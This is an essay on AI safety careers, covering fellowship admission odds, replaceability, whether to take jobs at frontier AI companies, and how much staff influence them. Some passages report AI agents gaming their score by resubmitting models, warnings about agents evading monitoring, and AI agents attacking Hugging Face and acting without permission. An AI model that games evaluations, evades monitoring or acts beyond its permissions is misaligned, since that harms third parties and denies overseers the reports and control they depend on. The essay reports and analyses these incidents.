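Admissions figures are stronger evidence than employers' impressions. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of its summer 2026 programme, 2,203 people applied, 126 (5.7%) received offers and another 63 went on a waiting list. Applicants could choose several tracks. Of those who chose empirical research, 6.4% received an offer from MATS, compared with 2.2% of those who chose computing infrastructure. Pivotal, which runs another research fellowship, usually accepts about 3% of applicants and puts the range for similar programmes at 1–5%.

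MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022, and competition has become much harder since. That doesn't show whether its fellows have become better. MATS staff say that fellows' technical ability has steadily improved, but one critic who has worked with them thinks the typical fellow has got worse, especially at explaining why AI might be dangerous. Both could be right if the programme now selects more for technical skill and less for interest in AI risk.

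An acceptance rate also isn't any particular person's chance of getting in. A strong applicant has a better chance than a weak one, and people can apply to several programmes. With a 5% chance at each of five programmes, and independent decisions, someone would have a 23% chance of at least one offer:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The decisions aren't independent, because the same weaknesses will put off several programmes. The true chance is therefore lower for most people and higher for a few.

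The figures for what people do after a fellowship look much more encouraging. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety. He made this judgement quickly, with help from AI tools and without formally defining AI safety work, and he describes the result as a rough indication. The data include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, so some of those counted as working in AI safety may still have been looking for a permanent job.

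An 80% placement rate seems unlikely to hold for everyone now in training. If 2,000 people finish research fellowships in a year, 1,600 would have to find work in the field. According to the 2025 count, the number of technical safety staff is growing by 21% a year, which is about 130 extra jobs in a field of 600 and 630 in a field of 3,000. Some fellows will take policy jobs, do a PhD or replace staff who leave. But the placement rate will probably fall unless the field is much larger or growing much faster than these figures suggest.

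Placement rates don't show what the training achieved either. Programmes that select one applicant in twenty may be picking people who would have found safety jobs anyway. MATS asked about this indirectly in an early alumni survey, and about a quarter said the programme had brought a publication forward by at least a month. A later survey had 123 respondents, but answering was voluntary, and those who did were mostly the more successful and engaged alumni. Only a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how many people the training adds to the field.

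### Would someone else have done the job?

Taking one of 126 places may make a difference even when 2,203 people apply and someone else would have filled it. 80,000 Hours has heard people defend slightly harmful jobs at AI companies by saying that someone else would do them anyway, and doesn't find this very convincing. If a company offers you a job, you are probably better at the work than the next candidate, so you would do more harm if the work is harmful. High pay and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of skilled people, and that one more recruit increases the amount of work they do. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much, and that there is a strong moral case against doing harmful work yourself even if someone else would do it in your place.

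The argument and the reply apply to good jobs as well as bad ones. Suppose you would do an amount of good a in a job, and the next candidate would do b. If you take the job, that candidate does w somewhere else. The probability that the employer would have filled the post without you is r. Then:

effect of taking the job = a − r × (b − w)

Suppose a safety job has a = 1, b = 0.9 and r = 0.9. If the next candidate would do nothing for safety without this job, your effect is 0.19. If they would find another safety job and do 0.5 there, your effect rises to 0.64. If the post would have stayed empty without you, your effect is 1.0.

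In the earlier model, a year of pure capabilities work did 0.11 units of harm and a year in the safety job did 0.89 units of good. If replaceability reduces both to 19% of their size, the harm falls to 0.02 and the good to 0.17. The safety job still does about eight times as much good as the capabilities job does harm. Someone who uses replaceability to excuse a capabilities job therefore can't count the full value of the safety job they turned down, or of one they hope to get later.

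But the reduction probably differs between the two jobs. If a frontier company hires everyone who is good enough, r is low and an extra recruit does nearly the full 0.11 units of harm. If a safety group has four junior places because its one mentor can supervise four people, it will almost certainly fill them, and r is close to one. Junior safety jobs may then be more replaceable than capabilities jobs, the opposite of what people usually hope. Even so, the safety job has the larger effect on these numbers, with 0.17 units of good against 0.11 of harm.

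If employers are right about the shortage, r is probably much lower for senior jobs. A review of hiring in the field in spring 2026 also reported that several fellowships had accepted fewer people than they could take, so a good applicant wouldn't necessarily take anyone's place.

Applications only partly predict how much better the person who gets the job will be than the next candidate. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings and found that the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive groups. If applications explain 25% of the variation, two fellows who are one standard deviation apart in predicted performance differ by only half a standard deviation in their actual ratings, on average. A coding test that helped people get in didn't predict their ratings at all.

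These figures make selection look a little worse than it is. MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, and applications might predict ratings better if it had also admitted the weakest applicants. But replaceability depends on the difference between the last person to get an offer and the first on the waiting list, who are usually very similar. For someone close to that line, b is likely to be nearly as large as a. Narrowly missing a place is not strong evidence that an applicant would have been bad at the work.

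### When AI systems do the research

All of these estimates assume that people do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, tested whether AI agents could do some of it. The agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattering the user, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

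Four agents first surveyed the existing research on a failure. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, write it up as a short paper, train the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and share the result with the others. Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one it closed. They combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and forbade the agents from training on the tests or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

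For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

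For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

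The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each in model use. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, plus the price of the chips. A researcher who spent the full eight hours on an idea earned $1,200.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people couldn't try out their ideas and improve them. Few researchers expect their first idea to work without changes. The agents' score for each failure is also the best of about 150 noisy results, while people had about four ideas for each. If the scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about one. This makes the difference look larger than it is, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, since the chosen methods also passed tests that weren't used to choose them. Frontier companies may also employ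 stronger researchers than those who took part.

Another comparison is more worrying for people who mainly contribute ideas. Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which they chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the published research, most of which people wrote, so they always had human ideas to work from. For flattery, 98% of their methods built on an approach from a single 2023 paper. In a rougher test with one run for each version, removing the survey of earlier research reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29% to 21%. A researcher who publishes a good new approach might therefore help hundreds of automated attempts, even if telling the agents what to do next adds nothing.

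The experiment also covered only failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues say that agents have no target to optimise for when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test, and that failures which appear only after days of work are much slower to study. The agents also needed monitoring, which found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

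Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the worst problems in tasks where people can't easily tell good work from bad. Even if AI agents doing alignment research aren't trying to deceive anyone, their work could contain systematic errors that neither they nor the people checking it notice. Developers might then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a powerful system. If that is right, automation makes careful checking more valuable, because there is much more research to check and a mistake could affect many later results.

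In the earlier formula, agents add to N for work they can do. If they do as much as 1,000 extra researchers in a field of 600 people, one more person doing the same work adds V/1,600, about three-eighths of what they would have added before. Someone who invents a reliable test for a failure that nobody could measure has a different effect, because agents can then start working on that failure. The experiment supports the claim about work agents can already do better than the claim about new tests, because it measured how well agents use tests, not how much good a new test would do.

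Employers expect a similar change. The people Teichman interviewed said senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice when the code is badly designed. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, and more people who can choose good research questions and check what AI systems produce. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors, whom few had wanted in 2024, would become more valuable within two years.

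The people who made these forecasts were still mostly hiring Iterators at the time. Researchers usually learn to choose good questions and spot bad results by running a lot of experiments. If employers stop hiring juniors to run them, the shortage of senior researchers could get worse.

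## Should safety-minded people take non-safety jobs at frontier AI companies?

Frontier AI companies are among the best places to get the experience that safety employers want, but most of their jobs are not safety jobs. In its review of these companies, 80,000 Hours gives the verdict "it's complicated". It says that the overwhelming majority of roles there seem likely to speed up progress towards transformative AI, and that this may be the main effect of taking one, but it also thinks that some of the safety roles are among the most valuable jobs anywhere.

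80,000 Hours first published its review in June 2023 and rewrote it in August 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about people working for frontier AI companies. In September 2026, the review still dated its last substantial update to August 2024.

In the rewrite, 80,000 Hours is more cautious about what one employee can do. Its original summary said that many roles could do a lot to reduce risk, and it listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as an advantage. It now says "some roles", leaves governance out of its list of advantages, and advises that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining.

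80,000 Hours now advises against taking jobs that don't target severe risks unless you trust the company's leadership and structure enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. These jobs include research on stronger models, recruitment, sales and fundraising. It makes an exception for some supporting jobs, such as an operations role that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company. It also thinks the value of some jobs depends much less on the employer than others. For example, protecting powerful models from theft is probably good even at an irresponsible company, but working in its communications department is not.

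The review discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president.

### Is work after pretraining less harmful?

Developers first *pretrain* a language model by having it predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further to make it useful, which is called *post-training*. 80,000 Hours judges that post-training work speeds up AI progress less than pretraining work does. If that's right, a job in post-training is easier to defend.

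The growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to success, has weakened that defence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported an unusually clear test in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a finished pretrained model and rewarded it for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. With no further pretraining, the model's score on a hard American school mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. By August 2026 reinforcement learning had become an important part of OpenAI's work. When the company slowed down after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the work it held back included its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to its *Path to Astra*.

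One exam doesn't show how much of overall progress comes from reinforcement learning, and the method needs a strong pretrained model to start from. The review's reasoning has also held up better than its conclusion. It predicted that scale and better algorithms would matter most, and companies now apply both after pretraining. But "post-training" has become a poor guide to what a job does. It can mean teaching a model to summarise contracts in a client's preferred style or making reinforcement learning twice as efficient. The second job has much more in common with halving the cost of pretraining than with the first.

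### What could someone achieve from inside?

80,000 Hours points out that employees of frontier companies may have access to stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would elsewhere. This access is a good reason to take a safety job there but a weaker reason to take any other job, because an engineer working to speed up training may have little time to use it for safety. A non-safety job therefore needs another justification, and its defenders usually suggest influence over the company or helping a company that is more careful than its rivals to succeed.

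Expert 10, an anonymous respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey, agrees that speeding up capabilities is bad, but thinks one engineer's contribution is usually small and easy to outweigh. Expert 10 recommends that a safety-minded employee spend at least 95% of her working time doing the job well, because criticism counts for more when it comes from a high performer. The rest of her time would go to paying attention to what the company does, asking for explanations and objecting when something seems wrong.

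In the earlier model, which uses invented numbers, a year of pure capabilities work does as much harm as 0.11 years of safety research does good. If an employee makes up for that harm in 5% of her time, that time must be about 2.2 times as valuable as safety research. This is believable if her managers listen to her. But a year of bottleneck work does as much harm as 0.8 years of safety research does good, so the same 5% would have to be 16 times as valuable. Frontier companies have more bottleneck jobs than other employers do.

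Expert 4 would recommend taking a capabilities role to lobby for safety only if the role is very senior. Expert 11 thinks the risk from AI depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to develop transformative AI can deal with one another in good faith and agree on rules that keep smaller developers from doing something rash. Expert 11 therefore considers a capabilities job at one of those companies worthwhile if the employee can honestly convince one major company that another is 1% less likely to betray it after getting transformative AI first. Expert 11 thinks a 0.1% reduction might be too small, and 10% more than enough.

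Few jobs could meet that standard. LinkedIn listed about 10,500 OpenAI employees in July 2026. Even if together they removed all of a rival's distrust, each person's equal share would be about 0.01%, a hundredth of what Expert 11 asks for. The argument works for people who deal with other companies or advise those who do. Expert 11 also says that anyone who can't judge whether they are improving relationships between companies should probably stay out of capabilities research.

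Any good engineer helps her employer succeed, so she can strengthen a careful company without having personal influence there. As an example of what such a company can do, 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's 2023 *responsible scaling policy*, which set out the precautions the company would take as its models became more dangerous. The policy seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within about a year.

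Whether this justifies a job depends on how much safer the careful company is. Suppose its AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 30% chance, and that one recruit makes the careful company 1 in 10,000 more likely to get there first. She reduces the risk by:

1/10,000 × (30% − 20%) = 1 in 100,000

If her work also brings powerful AI closer, whichever company wins, and this raises the risk by more than that, she does harm overall. If the difference between the companies is two percentage points, the benefit falls to 1 in 500,000. 80,000 Hours warns that the difference may be small, because all these companies face the same commercial pressure to build more powerful systems quickly.

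Its comparison of the companies is also out of date. In 2024 it described Meta as the only leading company that had not expressed concern about catastrophic risk. Two years later, Meta's chief scientist signed a letter about that risk. But a statement of concern costs much less than a safety programme, and 80,000 Hours recommends looking at what companies spend money on.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

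Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, where he led research on the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained his decision to join Anthropic, where he would help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should think and behave. The job is hard to classify as either safety work or general work, because the document both improves the product and sets limits on it.

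One objection to the job, which Carlsmith raises himself, is that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with that. He gives this some weight but thinks instructions could still matter, partly because a model might cause a disaster by following badly written ones, and because they affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also expected to learn a lot from seeing up close what he had studied from a distance.

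He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. But he doesn't think the decision depends on it, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall. He is thinking partly of people who work on safety at companies he trusts less than Anthropic. The argument is much stronger for them than for someone whose job is to help the company grow, because her work does good only if the company's growth does good.

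Carlsmith works at Anthropic despite severe reservations, most of which opponents of such jobs could cite. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important part in that. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try. He still thinks someone should work out how to make these systems safe, because the main benefit of a slowdown is more time for that work. He also worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety field's talent, and admits that he is adding to the problem.

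He took some precautions, agreeing with Anthropic that he needs its approval only for public writing about his work there, and planning his finances so that he could leave comfortably even if his shares lost their value. Most applicants have less bargaining power than a well-known writer. His decision shows that a thoughtful person can accept nearly all the premises of the argument against these companies and still join one, but it gives little support to joining as an ordinary product engineer.

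### The case for refusing

Expert 5 compares the companies to people pulling an asteroid towards the Earth in the hope of making a profit, without a plan for keeping everyone alive. Expert 5 therefore considers it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances, release models openly, or show off results that make other people want to enter the field. A frontier company can hardly avoid showing off such results, because it needs investors and customers. Expert 5 also warns against "paper-thin excuses" about how capabilities work might one day help alignment.

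Some people tell every engineer who asks to refuse all jobs at frontier AI companies, including safety jobs. They argue that anyone good enough to be hired by one can already do useful research elsewhere, so she doesn't need the training. They also argue that new employees have little influence, and that those who keep pressing unpopular points soon lose it. To an engineer who hopes to warn the public if something goes badly wrong, they reply that companies restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff. They add that she could probably give only one warning, and would have to choose the moment without knowing whether outsiders would find her evidence convincing.

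The Hugging Face attack supports their doubts about warnings. It was public before OpenAI realised its own agents were probably responsible, so a willing whistleblower there might have had nothing to report. But the companies later published a good deal about what had happened, and they needed employees who could investigate it.

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues specifically against safety jobs. Ellen doubts that researchers can ever invent general methods for containing these systems, because other engineers keep making them more complicated and connecting them to more of the world. Meanwhile the research helps the company in other ways. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models make better products, and a study of dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Visible safety work also helps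 the company to recruit idealistic people and reassure politicians. Finally, managers under competitive pressure can move safety researchers on to product work. (Ellen had heard that this was happening at Google DeepMind, but only at third hand, and couldn't confirm it.)

Only some of these arguments apply specifically to companies. If safe containment is impossible, safety research is futile wherever people do it, which is a reason to work on stopping AI development rather than to do the same research at a university. Academic researchers also help companies make better products when they publish. The arguments about reputation and managers are specific to companies, and they are the hardest to answer. A safety researcher can publish good work and still make it easier for her employer to hire the people who build the next model.

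Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original review, replied that 80,000 Hours disagreed. He said that working at these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the main reason 80,000 Hours advertised such jobs. He referred Ellen to the review for the arguments and didn't answer the four points separately. 80,000 Hours had removed one advertisement Ellen complained about, for a software engineer on a team working with human data, because the job looked more like capabilities work than it had at first. Six months after this exchange, the rewritten review told readers to avoid most non-safety roles at companies they didn't strongly trust. This brought 80,000 Hours closer to Ellen's view of non-safety jobs, but not of safety jobs.

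Ellen's more original point is that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these companies, everyone who listens to them would learn that something was wrong, which no single refusal could achieve. Expert 3 similarly thinks that conscientious people could change the culture by collectively refusing capabilities work, and that those who accept it weaken the effect. One commenter on Ellen's post predicted instead that the remaining staff would become less worried if worried people stayed away, because members of an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs. The commenter preferred capabilities jobs to safety jobs for influencing colleagues, who expect a safety researcher to raise the alarm and might take it more seriously from an engineer.

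### Have concerned staff changed what companies do?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It said that AI research might soon be largely automated and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing this progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

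That day, the list had 1,134 signatures, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Carlsmith signed. About a quarter of the signatures were anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an estimate from that evening that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

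The signatures on the statement are good evidence that many people inside these companies are worried, but poor evidence that worried staff changed company policy. The people who set the policy signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic cited its own research on AI systems that help to build their successors in explaining its endorsement. Staff may well have persuaded their managers before the statement came out, but the managers could equally have made it safe for staff to sign.

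The endorsements also required little of the companies. Nate Soares thought the statement still understated the danger, and Mowshowitz, who considers it the most important such letter in years, agrees that the wording was softened to attract signatures. According to the statement, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories were asking a government for something they didn't think they could get from their employers.

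Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training "partly in response" to the employees' letter, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But the incidents would explain the pauses even without the letter. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack before the letter came out. By the next day, Mowshowitz had referred to a podcast in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had partly halted work to deal with the problem. The letter may have made the pauses longer or easier to announce, but nobody has shown that it caused them.

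Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter. He called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. He said he was convinced by AI's growing ability to build better AI and by the Hugging Face attack, neither of which was staff pressure. He took his title from the employees' statement, but he had signed it himself, so this doesn't show who influenced whom.

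Other explanations also fit the timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leader loses less than its rivals from an industry-wide slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the essay was well timed partly because of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation had just brought safety concerns to a much wider public. Coxon had also signed the July statement, so his case suggests that leaving can attract more attention than signing, but it doesn't show that he prompted Amodei's essay. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Some of those discussions presumably involved worried employees, but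 outsiders can't tell how much they mattered.

Amodei later described a more specific way for individuals to influence companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Almost every time, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He has an obvious interest in this being true, and he doesn't say which practices spread in this way. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about.

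If Amodei is right, the influence comes from turning a job down and saying why. Someone who refuses every frontier company can do that too, without then helping to speed up AI development.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is the clearest example of staff forcing a company to change course, though many people worried about AI risk disliked the change. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Altman, accusing him of dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, he regained control, and the board was replaced. The threat plausibly caused this outcome, because the company would have had little left without its staff. It worked because a very large number of employees wanted the same thing and it suited the company's commercial interests, advantages that a worried minority lacks.

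In spring 2024 several senior members resigned from OpenAI's *superalignment* team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. They complained of a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Outsiders learned something important about the company from the resignations, which also contributed to 80,000 Hours making its advice more cautious. The resignations don't seem to have won more support for the team's work, but they can't be shown to have made things worse, because OpenAI might have closed the team anyway.

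Until May 2024 OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. 80,000 Hours says that a public outcry made OpenAI stop. This is the best example of pressure making a company behave more responsibly, but the pressure came from the public once the terms were known. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter in June asking companies to give up such agreements where they concern risk. The letter can't have caused OpenAI's change, which came first. The agreements also make it harder to judge every earlier case, because some people who tried to change the company from inside and failed were not free to say so.

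If safety-minded employees make a frontier company more cautious, the effect should be clearest at Anthropic, where so many of them work. In its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Three months earlier, Carlsmith had written that he wished he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race when that was the right decision.

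There is no public evidence that staff pressure caused the removal or that staff tried to prevent it. Some safety researchers may have supported it, reasoning that a pause by one company would only let a less careful one take the lead. The removal does show that employing many worried people isn't enough to preserve a commitment that has become hard to keep. The policy might have been even weaker without them, though nobody can know what would have happened.

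These cases give a job applicant little reason to expect to change a frontier company's most important decisions. They are weaker evidence about small decisions, such as whether a team runs an extra test before a release, because those rarely become public. Influence is a possible bonus for someone who would be doing safety work anyway, but anyone who needs it to justify work that speeds up AI is relying on an effect that nobody has clearly demonstrated.

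### Which jobs can each side defend?

People disagree about particular jobs mostly because they disagree about whether other benefits can outweigh the harm of speeding up AI, and whether safety work inside a company stays separate from the race. 80,000 Hours and Experts 10 and 11 think the benefits can sometimes outweigh the harm. Expert 9 is much less willing to accept acceleration but thinks teams that genuinely care about alignment probably do good, even at companies people criticise. Ellen thinks the companies absorb safety work into the race. The table applies these three views to some typical jobs.

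| Job | Benefits can outweigh speed | Avoid speed, but safety teams can help | Companies absorb safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making large training runs cheaper | Rarely | No | No |
| Promoting the company to investors | Only if you trust it to lead | No | No |
| Adapting models for ordinary customers | Sometimes | Usually not | No |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
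| Alignment research | Yes | Yes, on a team that cares about it | No |

The first two columns give the same answer for most of the jobs in the table, so many applicants can decide without settling how bad acceleration is. The columns differ on jobs that have a modest effect on speed and an unusual benefit. On 80,000 Hours' premises, such a job is easier to defend if the employee will have a real say in decisions, and if the company will keep her capabilities discoveries private and would use a lead to reduce risk. Expert 9 advises looking at the team as well as the company, because some organisations that talk a lot about safety have large teams working to speed up capabilities.

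On the strictest view, a job at a company trying to build superintelligence is unacceptable regardless of these details. An applicant who accepts that view would still have reason to follow Expert 5's advice and check that an ordinary software firm keeps its research closed, since working for a firm that publishes a cheaper way to train large models could do more harm than some jobs at a frontier company.

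Before starting, a person who accepts an offer should ask who can reassign her and what happens if she refuses, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles instead. She should also read the terms on criticising the company after leaving, and check how much money she would lose by resigning in the first year. If that is more than she could bear to lose, she probably won't follow through on a plan to resign if the work becomes harmful.

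## Is a general machine learning job a good route into safety work?

Many people who can't yet get a safety job plan to take a general machine learning job and switch later. In 2019, Wiblin asked both of his guests about someone who knows machine learning well and wants to work on safety but has no offer, perhaps because of limits on how fast safety teams can grow.

Kohli saw little conflict between general machine learning jobs and safety work, because he thought people in any machine learning job could ask why a system works and how it might fail. He told Wiblin and Harris that this doesn't require a PhD, and that people should look for workplaces that give them room to learn about a problem rather than just apply a known tool. He also thought trying to break simple models was an underrated way to learn. For example, someone could draw a four that twenty people would recognise but a digit-reading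 model would misread, then work out why.

Wiblin suggested to Christiano that a general machine learning job was probably worth taking, because it would have roughly no net effect itself but would build skills for later safety work, which would matter much more. Christiano said this seemed basically right, though he was somewhat hesitant to advise people to do something neutral now for the sake of an opportunity later.

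Christiano supported the advice by comparing a world like ours with one in which twice as many people work on machine learning and AI, and half of them really care about the long term. He thought the second world would be better, even though it would have less time to work on alignment. He expected the same to be true on a smaller scale, with the first few people to join probably doing the most good. But he would prefer that the newcomers spend their time thinking deeply about the long term instead.

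In the earlier model, an imaginary field of 6,000 people produces 600 units of safety work and 5,400 of capability work a year. If dangerous AI is 20 years away, the field will have done 12,000 units of safety work by then. If 6,000 people who care about the long term join and spend 10% of their time on safety, like everyone else, dangerous AI arrives in ten years and the safety total is still 12,000. If they spend 20%, it arrives in about 10.6 years and the total rises to about 19,000. If they spend none, the total falls below 5,700. So their concern helps only if it changes what they work on or how the rest of the field behaves. Christiano expected it to do both, since he thought a field that included them would be much more likely to handle problems well.

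Wiblin wondered whether these people would matter for long, because everyone in machine learning might share their worries in 10 or 20 years. Christiano agreed that researchers would become more interested in problems as the problems became obvious. But he thought people's beliefs about AI were changing faster than their values, so a field that nobody joined out of concern for the long term would still make different decisions.

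### What does a general job teach?

People can learn most of the skills that experimental safety teams need in a general machine learning job. According to 80,000 Hours, experimental safety research involves a lot of programming and machine learning engineering, and the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to work as one. Strong software engineers can apply for some safety jobs without any background in machine learning.

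Two hiring tests give an idea of the standard, though both are several years old. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to talk to people who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. An engineer could learn to do either without working on safety.

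A general job is worse preparation for other kinds of safety work. Theoretical researchers need less engineering and more knowledge of the alignment problem. People who lead research need to choose good questions, and the vast majority have a PhD, which takes four to six years. Some jobs at AI companies teach little that is useful for safety. Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours survey cites raising money for a company and publicising its results as examples.

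A general job can also show people whether they like the work. 80,000 Hours says that for many people the best test of their fit for safety research would be a non-safety job as a machine learning engineer. Someone who hates debugging training runs can find that out before taking one of the few places on a safety team.

### Two careers from 2018

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, interviewed two engineers who had moved into the field quickly. One of them, Daniel Ziegler, studied computer science at MIT, dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, and then spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He read one or two papers a day from a list of 50 important ones on deep reinforcement learning and reproduced a handful, sometimes programming for 12 hours a day. OpenAI hired him as an engineer on its safety team.

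Catherine Olsson took a less direct route. She left a PhD in computational neuroscience with a master's degree and became a software engineer at OpenAI. She then moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, to study how small changes to an input can make a model fail, and later joined Anthropic. Olsson advised people to find the smallest step that would bring them closer to the work they wanted. For example, a software engineer could take a statistics course and ask for some data science work in her current job.

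Ziegler's story is, if anything, an argument against a long detour, since he practised what the job required and then applied. He thought others could do the same. But he already had an excellent education, and he applied when far fewer people wanted to work on AI safety. Wiblin and Harris also chose to interview two people for whom this approach had worked, so the interviewees' careers show that moving quickly was possible in 2018 but not how often people who try it succeed.

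### Critch's advice to junior researchers

In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, Bensinger (2018) published an email in which Critch objected to telling people who care about safety to go into capabilities research, unless they are very junior and using it to learn. Critch mainly feared that they would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies would then be full of worried people, and everyone would have a false sense that somebody was dealing with the problem. He was less worried that they would speed up AI or fail to change their employer's culture.

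He had seen this happen among researchers who cared about climate change. Some studied the roots of an arbitrary species of tree and, when he asked how this would help, described a long chain of steps that might lead to something useful. Others had estimated their chances of soon finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the atmosphere, which he thought was much better. He didn't mind society paying for the root research, but he objected to calling it climate work.

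Critch gave different advice to worried people choosing their own careers, and said he didn't want to discourage them from capabilities research. He told them to get into a good graduate school and first learn whatever would help them understand safety, without worrying whether their early results were useful to anyone else. Once they could contribute to safety research, they should do so directly. On this view, an engineer can take the speech recognition job to learn, but she shouldn't persuade herself that reducing transcription errors will prevent a catastrophe.

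One commenter doubted that Critch could separate capabilities from safety so neatly. If models could learn from fewer examples, for instance, it might be easier to teach them what people want. This may be true, but someone rationalising their work in the way Critch describes would say the same thing. His question about the bacterium is a good way to tell a sound argument from a rationalisation, because answering it means estimating the probability that this person's work will have this effect.

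Another commenter thought it was normal for most people in a field to be unstrategic. In their rough model, the 4% of people who choose their work strategically make 64% of the important advances. The other 96% still make 36% of them, so it may be better to let the field grow than to discourage people who might rationalise. But the model covers only advances, and Critch was concerned that a crowd of worried people could make a dangerous project look safe.

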